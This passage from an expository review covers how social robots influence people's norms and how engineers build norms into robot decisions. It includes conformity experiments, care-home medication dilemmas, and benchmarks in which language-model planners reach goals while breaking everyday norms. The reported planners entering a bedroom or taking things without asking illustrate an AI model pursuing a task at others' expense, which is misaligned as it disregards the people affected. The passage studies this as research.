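The robot fetches the plastic vase without waiting for confirmation, which saves time if the person meant well. Jackson and Williams accept that a robot should wait where a wrong guess could have serious consequences. For example, if Bob asks Robin for "the tablets" and Robin is allowed to hand over only one of two bottles of medicine, it should check that he means that one. Very vague requests raise a different problem, because a robot told to "take the thing to the place" might have to simulate thousands of meanings. In an earlier version of the paper, Jackson and Williams (2020) suggest that the robot could instead say which phrases it didn't understand.

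In an evaluation of the algorithm, 80 American adults watched a video in which someone alone in an office decides to take a bonus and tells Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it gives the algorithm's reply, that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Viewers of the second version rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate, and they were much less likely to think it approved of the theft (Bayes factors from about 800 to 13,000). Viewers of the second version also considered the theft itself less permissible, with a smaller but still strong Bayes factor of 18.7.

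This experiment avoids the main weakness of the first, because the person made the same request in both versions and only the robot's reply differed. The reply therefore seems to affect people's own judgments. But nobody rated the theft before watching, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it. The version with the question also ended before the robot could refuse. Jackson and Williams doubt that a later refusal would have removed the difference, but they did not test this.

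### Pressure from a group of robots

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but when the rest of the group, who secretly worked for Asch, all gave the same wrong answer, participants gave it too about a third of the time. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with robots in place of Asch's helpers.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues had 60 adults judge the lines alone, with three people or with three Nao robots, each 58 centimetres tall. On 12 of the 18 turns, the other people or the robots all gave the same wrong answer. Adults made more mistakes when the people were wrong but not when the robots were. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, alone or with the robots. The children became less accurate when the robots were wrong, and 74%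 of their wrong answers on those turns matched the robots'. On the other turns they did no worse than children working alone, so the robots were not simply distracting them.

The study had no group of children facing human peers, so we don't know whether robots influence children less than other children do. The comparison between children and adults is also inexact because the two groups were told different things. The adults had read that the study was about the eyesight of humans and robots, which may have made them readier to suspect that the robots were wrong, while the children heard only that they were taking an "eye test". The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought in the robots. Vollmer and colleagues reply that robots usually belong to someone, so they may often pass on their owners' authority. Vollmer also suggests, in Bielefeld University's *Children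 Put on by Robots* (2018), that children may see such small robots as on their own level.

Adults are more likely to go along with robots when the answer is not obvious. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, had 30 people play a game with three small robots, in which they chose the picture that best matched a word such as "irony". Half of the players saw the robots' choices before making their final choice. When all three robots had picked the same picture and the player had picked another, these players switched to the robots' picture 29% of the time, compared with 6% for players who couldn't see the robots' choices. Many players stopped following the robots after the robots turned out to be wrong.

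The players may have used the robots' choices as evidence rather than giving in to pressure, since it can be sensible to follow others when unsure. But uncertain cases are the more relevant ones for norms. Judging whether a joke about a classmate went too far is more like matching a picture to a word than comparing two lines, and people often settle such questions by seeing what others think.

In *Adults still can't resist*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) used Asch's line-judgment task but made robots a minority in the group, which they consider more likely in daily life. They found that a single robot in a group contributed to conformity among adults. When the robot instead gave the right answer against the majority, participants conformed less and became more accurate, though a human dissenter helped more. When the robot gave a different wrong answer, participants conformed less but were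 no more accurate.

A robot might have more influence if it seemed to understand what people care about. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* with two Furhat robots and 17 students and researchers at Ghent University. Both robots described pictures. The "value-aware" robot related the pictures to human life, for instance by saying how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, while the other praised the colours. Participants also chose which of two words better fitted a set of images representing a value, heard each robot's choice, and could then change their own.

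Most participants could tell which robot was meant to be value-aware, and they rated it as more loyal, but they did not follow it more. They changed their answer in 23% of trials when both robots disagreed with them (about 15 changes), in 3% when only the value-aware robot disagreed (about three), and in 1% when only the other robot did (about one). These counts are far too small to rule out a modest advantage for the value-aware robot. The researchers had also picked images that both words fitted about equally well, so participants lost nothing by changing an answer. The results are better evidence that two robots in agreement can make people hesitate, since participants also took longer to answer when both disagreed with them.

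### Robots as moral advisers

A robot can also try to influence people openly by giving them advice. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* reports an experiment in which 555 people read a version of the mine-train dilemma where the repairman asks a human or robot assistant what to do. Whether the assistant was a human or a robot, readers trusted it more if it recommended saving the four miners (4.7 against 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 7). At least in this dilemma, then, people may expect the same advice from a robot as from a human.

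But readers held robots to a higher standard. They blamed a robot more than a human for recommending that the repairman do nothing (5.3 against 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also had less moral trust in robots overall, even though they considered a robot that recommended the switch more capable than a human who did. The blame figures exclude the 39% of people in the robot groups who did not accept that a robot could be blamed. Nobody had to act on the advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow it.

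Boyoung Kim, Ruchen Wen and colleagues measured how people behaved when they could earn extra money by cheating. Beforehand, a robot advised them to be honest, appealing to a duty, to the virtue of being an honest person, or to the person's role, as in Confucian ethics. An experiment in 2021 hinted that the appeal to duty worked best, but larger ones published in 2024 found that none of the three reliably reduced cheating. Robots may therefore weaken norms by accident more easily than they strengthen them on purpose. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because changing a rating is much easier than turning down money.

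People can also approve of a robot's moral advice without wanting to depend on it. In an experiment published in 2026, participants asked moral questions of Delphi, an AI system trained to answer them, through either a human-like robot or a website. They rated both versions as trustworthy and highly morally competent, but were hesitant about relying on such systems in future. Delphi also gave no reasons for its judgments, which counted against it. An adviser should give reasons even if people would follow its advice without them, because a person can examine a reason and reject it.

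### From a changed answer to a changed norm

On Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on what people expect of one another, so it doesn't weaken just because one viewer becomes more lenient about knocking over computers. To weaken the norm, a robot would have to change what many people believe others do or approve of. This could happen if the same software spoke to thousands of people, or if a robot asked its question in front of a whole class, where every pupil would know that the others had heard it.

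No experiment described here shows a robot changing people's norms. The clarification and conformity studies recorded people's answers within minutes of hearing the robot. Jackson and Williams list as open questions how long the influence lasts and whether it ends when people leave the room. The samples were also small, and most participants in the picture game and the Ghent study were students or researchers. A better test would place robots in some classes but not others for a school year, then compare how the pupils treat one another's belongings after the robots are gone.

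### Why children matter most

Children have more reason than adults to infer norms from a robot's behaviour, because they are still learning which norms exist and how serious each one is. An adult who hears a robot offer to break a phone can dismiss it as a software fault, but a seven-year-old may not know that software has such faults. If the robot is her tutor, her school has also told her to learn from it.

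Children are also likely to make the kind of request that causes the problem. Jackson and Williams mention observations of children spontaneously abusing robots, and a child testing a robot tutor might well tell it to "hide her bag". If two girls have left bags on the floor, the robot should say it won't hide anyone's bag, without asking which one the child means.

The evidence that this would harm children is still indirect. The clarification experiments tested only adults, and the children who followed the robots were judging lines, not right and wrong. Vollmer says in the Bielefeld University announcement that researchers don't really know how robots affect children's development. But if schools noticed an influence on children's norms only years later, they would find it hard to undo, so precautions are reasonable before the evidence is complete. Vollmer and colleagues call for discussion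 of whether regulation should protect children who interact with social robots.

Teachers can take a simpler precaution in the meantime. Asch found that people conformed much less if even one other group member disagreed with the majority. A teacher could show children that they may disagree with the robot by sometimes contradicting it in front of the class and praising pupils who catch its mistakes.

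## How can values and norms be built into a robot's decisions?

Pupils and teachers can catch some of a robot's mistakes about norms, but a robot that talks to people all day must get most of its decisions right on its own. Its software therefore has to hold values and norms in a form that affects its actions. Engineers have tried different forms, from scores for each value to norms that people teach the robot in a game.

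### What a robot has to represent

The bare instruction "keep quiet" is of little use to a robot. It is right in a library, rude when a resident has asked a question and dangerous in a fire. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, argue that a robot also needs to know the context in which a norm applies, whether the norm requires, permits or forbids the action, and how strongly people demand it of one another. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm like this:

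N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

The table below explains each symbol, using a norm for a robot that delivers medicine in a care home. The numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | The norm | Announce yourself when you bring medicine |
| S | The community that has the norm | The home's staff and residents |
| C | The context, including the robot's role | The robot, as a nurse's assistant, is at a resident's door with medicine |
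| A | The action | Saying who it is and why it has come |
| D | The deontic (duty-related) operator: required, permitted or forbidden | Required |
| f | The force of the demand, which places D on a scale from −1 (strictly forbidden) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (strictly required) | 0.7 |
| P | The prevalence, or how far the community actually follows the norm | 0.9 |

Force and prevalence usually go together, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz note that strong demand sometimes persists while compliance declines. For example, everyone in the home might insist that staff should knock, even though half the staff have stopped. A robot that only copied the staff would stop knocking too.

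Ordinary words already express how strong a norm is. "Suggested" is weaker than "required", and "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". People largely agree on the order of such words, so a nurse could set a norm's strength by choosing a word instead of a number.

The three kinds of norm each affect a robot's planning: a requirement gives the robot a goal, a permission lets it keep a goal it already has, and a prohibition makes it drop a goal or find another way to reach it. Checking every possible plan against every prohibition could take too much computing. Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore suggest that the robot start from the requirements of its current context and ask about any goal that isn't among them.

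This works only if the robot has the right requirements for each place. In one experiment that Malle, Rosen and colleagues report, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and listed what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for eight places. Of the 80 requirements, 70 were each listed for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A robot that moves from the dining room to the chapel may therefore keep many of its prohibitions, but it will need a new list of requirements.

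A robot also has to notice when it has moved to a different place. In their 2015 work on norm networks, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil explored two models of how a context brings norms to mind, and the 2019 paper describes two options for a robot. The robot could first identify the kind of place it is in and then activate all the norms for that place. Alternatively, individual features, such as someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, could each activate their own norms, without the robot deciding that it is in a meeting. In both cases, the norms for a place form a network with the most widely shared ones at the core. The second option works better in unfamiliar places, but one misleading object can activate the wrong norm.

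### Choosing plans by weighted values

Norms with different strengths still have to compete with one another and with the robot's other goals. One solution is to score every plan by its effect on the user's values. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, built a planner of this kind in 2017, and Dignum and colleagues refer to it in their account of Robin, the care robot that must decide whether to order Abe a pizza. The planner works as follows:

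1. A programmer lists the ways of reaching a goal. For supper, these are toast, a frozen meal, or pizza from a local shop or from a cheaper multinational company.
2. The programmer notes how much each plan adds to or takes from four values: desire, health, wealth and sustainability.
3. Each value has a target and a current level, which falls over time if nothing is done to promote it.
4. The planner works out how far each plan would leave the values below their targets, and chooses the plan with the smallest total shortfall.

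The total shortfall is:

Σ w(v) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

Here v is a value, w(v) is its weight for the task, T(v) is its target and S(v) is the level the plan would leave it at. A value above its target has a shortfall of zero. Because the formula squares each shortfall, one large shortfall matters more than several small ones.

In the main example, the weights are equal and every target is 100. Desire starts at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the published numbers.

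| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

The figures for the local pizza are averages, because the user will walk to the shop in good weather and drive in bad. Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza, but the formula ranks the frozen meal higher, because desire is already above its target and the frozen meal does better on the other three values. The published formula or numbers probably contain a mistake. An advantage of the method is that anyone who has the numbers can find such a mistake.

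The planner can take account of what Abe has eaten lately, which a fixed ranking of values can't do. If he has eaten well for weeks, his health will be above its target, and one pizza will do little harm. If he orders pizza every night, his health will fall further below the target until the planner chooses a salad.

However, somebody has to decide that a pizza is worth 20 points of desire and that toast takes away 10 points of health, and the paper gives no way to measure either. The model also assumes that two conflicting values are never both important at the same time. This simplifies planning, but it rules out the hardest cases, in which a person's health and freedom both matter a great deal.

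### When a resident refuses his medicine

Suppose a resident in a care home tells the robot that he won't take his heart pill. The robot can accept his refusal, remind him again in an hour or tell a nurse. A simpler kind of scoring is enough to compare these three options. Each option gets a score from 0 to 10 on health, autonomy and privacy, where 10 is best. The robot multiplies each score by the weight of that value and adds up the results for each option. The numbers are illustrative.

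| Option | Health | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Remind him later | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Tell a nurse | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The choice then depends on the weights:

| Weights for health, autonomy and privacy | Accept | Remind later | Tell a nurse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 | Accept |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 5.6 | Remind later |
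| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 7.8 | Tell a nurse |

The resident and his daughter could agree on every score and still want the robot to do different things, because they weight the scores differently. Arithmetic cannot determine who should have the authority to set the weights.

The weights are also more precise than anyone's opinion. If privacy stays at 0.1, the robot switches from reminding the resident to telling a nurse when the weight of health passes 0.55. Few people could explain why 0.56 would be right for him and 0.54 wrong. When the result is this close, the robot should ask someone.

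The scores matter as much as the weights. If the pill is a mild painkiller, refusing it does little harm, and the health scores might be 8 for accepting the refusal, 8 for reminding and 9 for telling a nurse. Even with the weights that put health first, the robot would accept the refusal, which scores 8.6 overall, compared with 8.0 for reminding and 7.1 for telling a nurse. The robot therefore needs information about what each pill is for, which is easier to find out than how much the resident values his privacy.

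A robot can follow a strict rule without assigning weights to values. "Tell a nurse about every refused dose" would protect the resident's heart, but the robot would also report a refused painkiller, or a man who only wanted to finish his lunch before taking his pill. "Never tell anyone without permission" would protect the resident's privacy, but the robot would stay silent even if he missed his heart pill for a week. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) suggests that "do no harm" should be one of the basic principles for robots, especially in health care. But here, accepting the refusal could harm the man's health, and telling the nurse could harm his trust in the robot, so the principle doesn't rule out either option unless the robot has a way to compare the harms.

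Still, strict rules have the important advantage that people can know them in advance. A resident who has heard that the robot reports refused heart pills can decide what to say to it, but he can hardly work out a weighted sum. It seems best to use a few strict rules as limits and to use weights for the remaining choices. For instance, the robot might never force a pill on anyone and always call for help if someone has chest pain. People in the experiments on forced medication rejected such force from a machine, so many people would probably accept the first limit.

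### Rules that belong to a place

Many norms depend on where the robot is and what role it has there. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) group such norms into what they call an institution, which consists of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. Football is an institution in this sense, and so is buying and selling. An institution isn't tied to any particular person or place, so engineers can reuse it elsewhere.

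To use an institution, a robot needs a grounding, which specifies who and what in the real place fills each part. When children play football in a meadow, two trees count as the goalposts and Tom counts as the goalkeeper. In a care home, the institution for giving medicine might contain these norms, in a notation close to that of Tomic and colleagues:

- must(assistant, offer, medicine): the assistant has to offer the medicine.
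- at(assistant, discuss, private place): the assistant may discuss it only in a private place.
- before((assistant, ask, resident), (assistant, inform, nurse)): the assistant must ask the resident before informing the nurse.

In the care home, the robot is the assistant and the resident's bedroom is the private place. For Abe's house, the engineers would keep the norms but change the grounding, so the private place might be the kitchen and a visiting nurse would fill the role of nurse.

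The software then checks whether everyone can do what their role requires (a robot without a voice, for example, cannot discuss medicine) and whether a sequence of events satisfies every norm. In one example, a Nao robot gives cash to Sally, a shopkeeper, and receives a battery, which counts as a purchase. If Sally hands back the cash instead, it does not count, because the seller has to hand over the goods. The robot can also use the norm check to plan, by searching for a sequence of actions that passes.

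Tomic and colleagues demonstrated their system with a game in which a runner visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each one, while a catcher follows. Two robots played first. To let a child take over as the runner, the researchers only had to change who filled that role. The demonstration shows that the system can run a simple game, but the researchers did not measure whether people found the robots' behaviour appropriate.

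In this approach, a plan must satisfy every norm, so if the norms conflict, no plan passes, and the robot has no way to choose the least bad one. The system also gives each participant only one role, whereas Robin has several. Tomic and colleagues left overlapping institutions for later work, such as when children playing a game at school still have to follow the school's norms.

### SONAR

*SONAR* ("social norm aware robots"; Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a control architecture, the software that connects a robot's sensors, decisions and movements. The architecture combines written norms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a distance of two metres might be "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. This suits social norms because people say "don't stand too close" without giving a figure in centimetres.

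When someone approaches, a robot with SONAR goes through these steps:

1. It collects data from its cameras and microphones five times a second.
2. Fuzzy rules give the data a social meaning. If the person is close, the situation is probably personal, and if they are further away, it is probably social.
3. Norms determine what the robot must or must not do. It has to greet someone who is at a social distance and whom it hasn't greeted yet, and it must not start on any other topic first.
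4. The robot chooses a goal, such as greeting the person, and a plan for reaching it.
5. More rules adjust how it carries out the plan. In a personal situation, for instance, it lowers its voice.

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested SONAR in 2022 with 25 adults, mostly researchers and PhD students, at Delft University of Technology. Each person talked with a Nao robot twice, once when it ran SONAR and once when it ran a plain chatbot, in random order. Both versions used the same language model. The participants had to greet the robot, put on a captain's hat and act like a captain, pretend to tell it a secret, show interest in an object, and say goodbye.

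| Task | Times the robot responded as intended (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Greeting | 24 |
| Captain's hat | 25 |
| Secret | 18 |
| Interest in an object | 13 |
| Goodbye | 16 |

The average success rate was 77%, but this figure doesn't count the times when the robot started a behaviour at the wrong moment. It wrongly began to treat people as captains 11 times, because its rule only required a captain's hat to be visible, and the hat was lying on the table. It also started talking about objects 26 times when nobody had shown interest in them. In a care home, a robot with a rule like the one for the hat might treat a visitor as a nurse because a uniform was hanging on the door.

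Participants found the version with SONAR more sociable and considerate. They also found its behaviour more appropriate, and this was the largest difference. Of about 65 questions, 21 showed a significant difference in SONAR's favour, far more than chance would produce. The abstract also reports higher trust, but that difference was not significant in the detailed results.

The comparison can't show that norms caused the improvement. The robot with SONAR also started conversations, asked questions and moved more expressively, and people may have just liked a livelier robot. The trial also didn't test norm conflicts, because Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad had chosen rules that would not conflict. When someone told the robot a secret, its rule was to reassure them and use their name, but it had no rule about whether it could repeat the secret to anyone else.

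SONAR can also learn what the words in its rules mean. In simulations of two invented societies, the robot knew that people keep a medium distance in sociable situations, but not what distance counted as medium. It adjusted its estimates quickly after seeing 10 to 40 examples of each kind of situation, even when it misread a fifth of them. But people had written the rules, and Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad admit that nobody could write rules by hand for every situation. They hope later versions will learn new ones.

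### Learning norms from ordinary people

Malle, Bello and Scheutz explain why a robot can't learn norms just by watching what people do. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only queuing is a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because when everyone obeys them there is nothing to see. A robot that learned from watching pupils in class might also wrongly conclude that the teacher was breaking the rules by walking around. Praise helps little, since people don't praise each other for queuing. A robot that learned by trial and error would have to offend people to learn which actions to avoid.

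They therefore recommend a hybrid approach, in which designers give the robot a set of norms to start with and people then correct it. Malle, Rosen and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Researchers choose the community and the robot's role, such as assistant to the nurses in a hospital.
2. They collect the community's norms from surveys, training manuals and interviews. This is the robot's starting set.
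3. The robot plays a "norm learning game" with people from the community. It hears about a task and proposes what it would do, and they correct it.
4. After more rounds in virtual reality, the robot starts work and goes on learning.

In the game, a nurse might tell the robot to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes to go straight in because the door is open. The nurse can correct any of three mistakes. The robot may have misjudged the context, for example if a doctor is in the room. It may lack a norm, such as asking the chief physician before it collects pain medication. Or it may have given a norm the wrong priority, such as by putting entering the room ahead of announcing itself. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, so these mistakes don't disturb a real patient.

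Malle, Rosen and colleagues also treat efficiency as a norm. "Be efficient" might have a force of 0.3, so the robot would hurry unless a stronger norm, such as answering a patient's question, required it to stop. The robot receives a penalty for breaking a norm but no reward for obeying one, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for not crashing into things.

The researchers had not yet tested the whole procedure when they described it. Its main weakness is that the robot learns its teachers' faults along with their norms. If the nurses who play the game talk to confused patients as if they were children, the robot will learn to do the same. The researchers suggest that the robot could point out inconsistencies in its teachers' answers, which might lead them to reconsider. But this won't help when all the teachers share a prejudice, because their answers will then be consistent.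 Including patients among the teachers would probably help more, because they know how such treatment feels.

### Learning from ethicists' cases

*GENETH*, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a program that looks for a general principle that fits ethicists' answers to particular cases. The Andersons start from the idea that people have several duties, such as preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, and that no fixed ranking tells them what to do when these duties conflict. Ethicists may still agree about particular cases, which gives the program answers to learn from.

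In the medicine case, an ethicist might begin with two examples. If the resident refuses a painkiller, accepting his refusal is better than telling a nurse. If he refuses the heart pill and is in danger, telling a nurse is better. For each example, the ethicist also enters how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. The program then searches for a rule that gets both examples right, such as "tell a nurse if accepting the refusal would do serious harm". If the ethicist adds a case that the rule gets wrong, the program revises the rule.

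An earlier system, MedEthEx, suggests that learning an ethical principle may take surprisingly few cases. Anderson, Anderson and Armen used a type of medical dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties, and four training cases were enough for the system to produce a principle that covered the other combinations. The principle could still give wrong answers for those combinations, so it has to be tested on cases it did not learn from. In a later test of GenEth, ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or 88%.

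The Andersons have put a principle of this kind into a Nao robot. According to their article in Scientific American, the robot uses it to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medicine, and can also notify a doctor or other overseer if the patient keeps refusing. In a more recent version, the robot compares actions by seven duties, which include keeping itself charged and preventing the patient from sitting still for too long. Warning a patient scores −1 on the duty to respect autonomy, and notifying someone scores −2.

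An advantage of GenEth is that its decisions can be justified by citing cases. Each clause of the principle comes from particular cases, so a nurse who asks why the robot reported that a patient refused a pill could see the ones behind that decision. A weighted sum gives her only a number, and she would still have to ask where the weights came from.

*GenEth*, the 2018 journal version, argues optimistically that ethicists will agree, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This is plausible for painkillers, since nobody thinks a robot has a right to keep reminding a patient to take them. It is less convincing for privacy, because a daughter may well think the robot should tell her when her father refuses a pill, while he thinks it should not. Even if every ethicist sided with the father, the robot would have learned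 the ethicists' view and not the family's. The numbers are also a matter of judgement, because somebody had to decide that notifying a doctor is twice as bad for autonomy as giving a warning.

A robot could instead leave the whole choice to a language model, which needs no list of norms or table of duties. But then it would be much harder to find out which norms the robot was following.

### Handing over the decision or avoiding it

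A robot does not have to make every ethical decision itself. Dignum and colleagues describe two alternatives, human control and regulation. Under human control, a person takes part in the decision. The robot's role ranges from an autopilot, which a person supervises, to a guardian angel, which supervises the person. In the medicine case, an autopilot would hand out the pills while a nurse supervised, and a guardian angel would watch the nurse hand them out and speak up if she picked the wrong box.

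The robot also needs a rule for when to ask for guidance. Malle, Rosen and colleagues suggest that it could consult a supervisor before trading off norms whose force falls below some threshold, such as 0.5. This would keep it from deciding alone where the community's demands are weak. But conflicts between strong norms often matter more, so the robot should probably also ask when they occur and its options score almost the same.

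If the robot asks a nurse whether it should report that a resident refused a pill, it has already reported the refusal. It could avoid this by asking the resident first, or by asking the nurse in general terms what to do about refused heart pills before anyone has refused one. Handing the decision to a person also depends on somebody being free to answer. A nurse who gets forty questions a night will start approving whatever the robot proposes, and she will no longer really be making the decisions. When the robot does call her, it should tell her which pill it is, how many doses the resident has missed and what he said.

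Regulation means arranging the setting so that the dilemma never arises. Factories already control a robot's surroundings so closely that it has no moral decisions to make. A care home could have nurses hand out the heart pills and leave the vitamins to the robot. Or it could ask each resident on arrival what the robot should do if he refuses a medicine, and write the answer into his care plan. The robot would then follow the resident's instruction instead of guessing how much importance he gives each value.

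These arrangements still involve ethical decisions, but people make them earlier, with more time to think. Some of these arrangements also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. If an electronic dispenser recorded every dose, the robot would not have to report anyone, but only because the nurses would see everything, including the painkillers. A resident's instructions can also go out of date, for instance if the pills start to make him dizzy, so the robot should check that he still wants what he asked for.

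## Do robots run by language models follow norms that nobody has stated?

A care plan can specify what a robot should do when someone refuses a pill, but nobody writes down that the robot shouldn't drive between two people who are talking to deliver one. Engineers who use written norms or weighted values would have to think of such cases in advance. A language model might spare them this work, because its training text describes many social situations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use these models and found the research still largely exploratory. The most direct tests of unstated norms used text, pictures and simulations, not working robots.

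### From a camera image to a plan

A language model doesn't usually drive a robot's wheels. It writes a plan, and other software carries the plan out. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, used a simple version of this arrangement in a simulated world:

1. The model receives a list of actions the robot can perform, such as moving to an object, picking it up, opening a door, speaking to someone or waiting.
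2. It also receives the view from the robot's camera, a second copy of the view in which every object has a number, and an instruction, such as to find a friend's ball.
3. It writes a sequence of actions and gives the number of each object or person involved.
4. The software carries out the actions and gives the model a new picture. If the model judges that the task isn't finished, it plans again, for up to three rounds.

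Nothing in these steps makes the model check for norms. A question about whether a guest may walk into a host's bedroom brings up the norm, but an instruction to find a ball does not. To follow the norm while looking for the ball, the model has to pick out the bedroom from everything else in the picture, connect it with a norm about privacy and change its plan. It could answer the question correctly and still fail at any one of these.

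### What the models know

Language models know a lot about everyday norms, at least in that they can answer questions about them. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate different behaviours were in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked models to predict the average ratings. In May 2025, GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. In August 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 96% of participants. The comparison favours the models, because the participants were giving their own opinions and not trying to predict an average.

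The models also made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted that people would rate reading in church 2.73 out of 9, but they rated it 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers.

Language models are less accurate about how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. All four models estimated the differences between societies at about half their measured size or less. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour (average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33), and asking in the local language helped only modestly.

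A robot also has to recognise norms in what its camera shows. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 short stories about knocking, littering, queuing, punctuality and giving up a seat, and on four-panel comic strips of the same stories. The models answered questions such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. They got about 95% right from the text but only 84% from the pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% from the text and 92.5% from the pictures. The models had most trouble with stories in which someone punished bystanders for not objecting to a breach.

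These scores probably overstate how well the models would plan for a robot. Artists and image generators draw comic strips to convey a story, whereas a camera records whatever is in front of it. The models were also told, in the questions, to look for a norm. The set of stories was small, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

Knowing a norm is different from knowing how people react when someone breaks it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (September 2026) found that models overestimate how much people punish and intervene. In most situations people do nothing, and often that is the appropriate response. A robot with this bias might be too quick to rebuke someone.

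### Goals reached and norms broken

In a study published in June 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro act on norms when planning a robot's actions. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the robot can reach its goal by keeping a norm or by breaking it, and the picture shows what makes the norm relevant. Each model attempted every scene with the instruction alone, with a broad hint such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the rule itself.

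With the instruction alone, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but kept the norm in only 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. The planners kept the norm in 43.9% of trials with the hint and in 63.8% with the stated rule. Even with the rule, they reached the goal and kept the norm in only 50.6%.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table shows how often the three planners together kept each norm, in per cent.

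| Task | Norm | Instruction alone | Broad hint | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for directions | Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Find a drink at a friend's home | Don't take things without asking | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Take a toy when someone is in the way | Speak to the person first | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Cross the road | Use the crossing | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
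| Answer a family member | Go closer before speaking | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 |
| Wash hands | Turn off the running tap | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Pick up a toy from a collection point | Join the end of the queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Rest while out with a grandparent | Offer the older person the seat | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 |
| Find a friend's ball | Stay out of the bedroom | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Mop the floor | Put the mop back | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
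| Eat some bread | Wash the used bowl | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |

The planners could evidently put the mop back, since they did so half the time when told to. But some of the lowest scores may depend on when the task counted as finished, as well as on whether the planners followed norms. The trial stopped once the planner determined that it had eaten the bread. Many people would wash the bowl later, and a planner whose plan left the washing until later would have failed.

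When the planners were told not to interrupt a conversation, they interrupted less often, but the share of trials in which they also asked for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials they kept the norm but failed at the task. Zhao and colleagues had another model classify the failures. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials with the instruction alone to 12.5% with the rule stated, while failures to balance the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. The failure figures are approximate, because a human reviewer agreed with only 97 of 120 classifications. Still, they suggest that a robot has to learn both the norm and how to balance it with its task.

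"Keeping" a norm here means only that the planner's actions matched it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that a shared pattern of behaviour is a norm only if members of a group maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another. Nobody in the simulation rewarded or punished the planners.

### Why a description of the scene helped

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help with the same scenes. The results are again in per cent.

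| Help given | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Broad hint | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Rule stated | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
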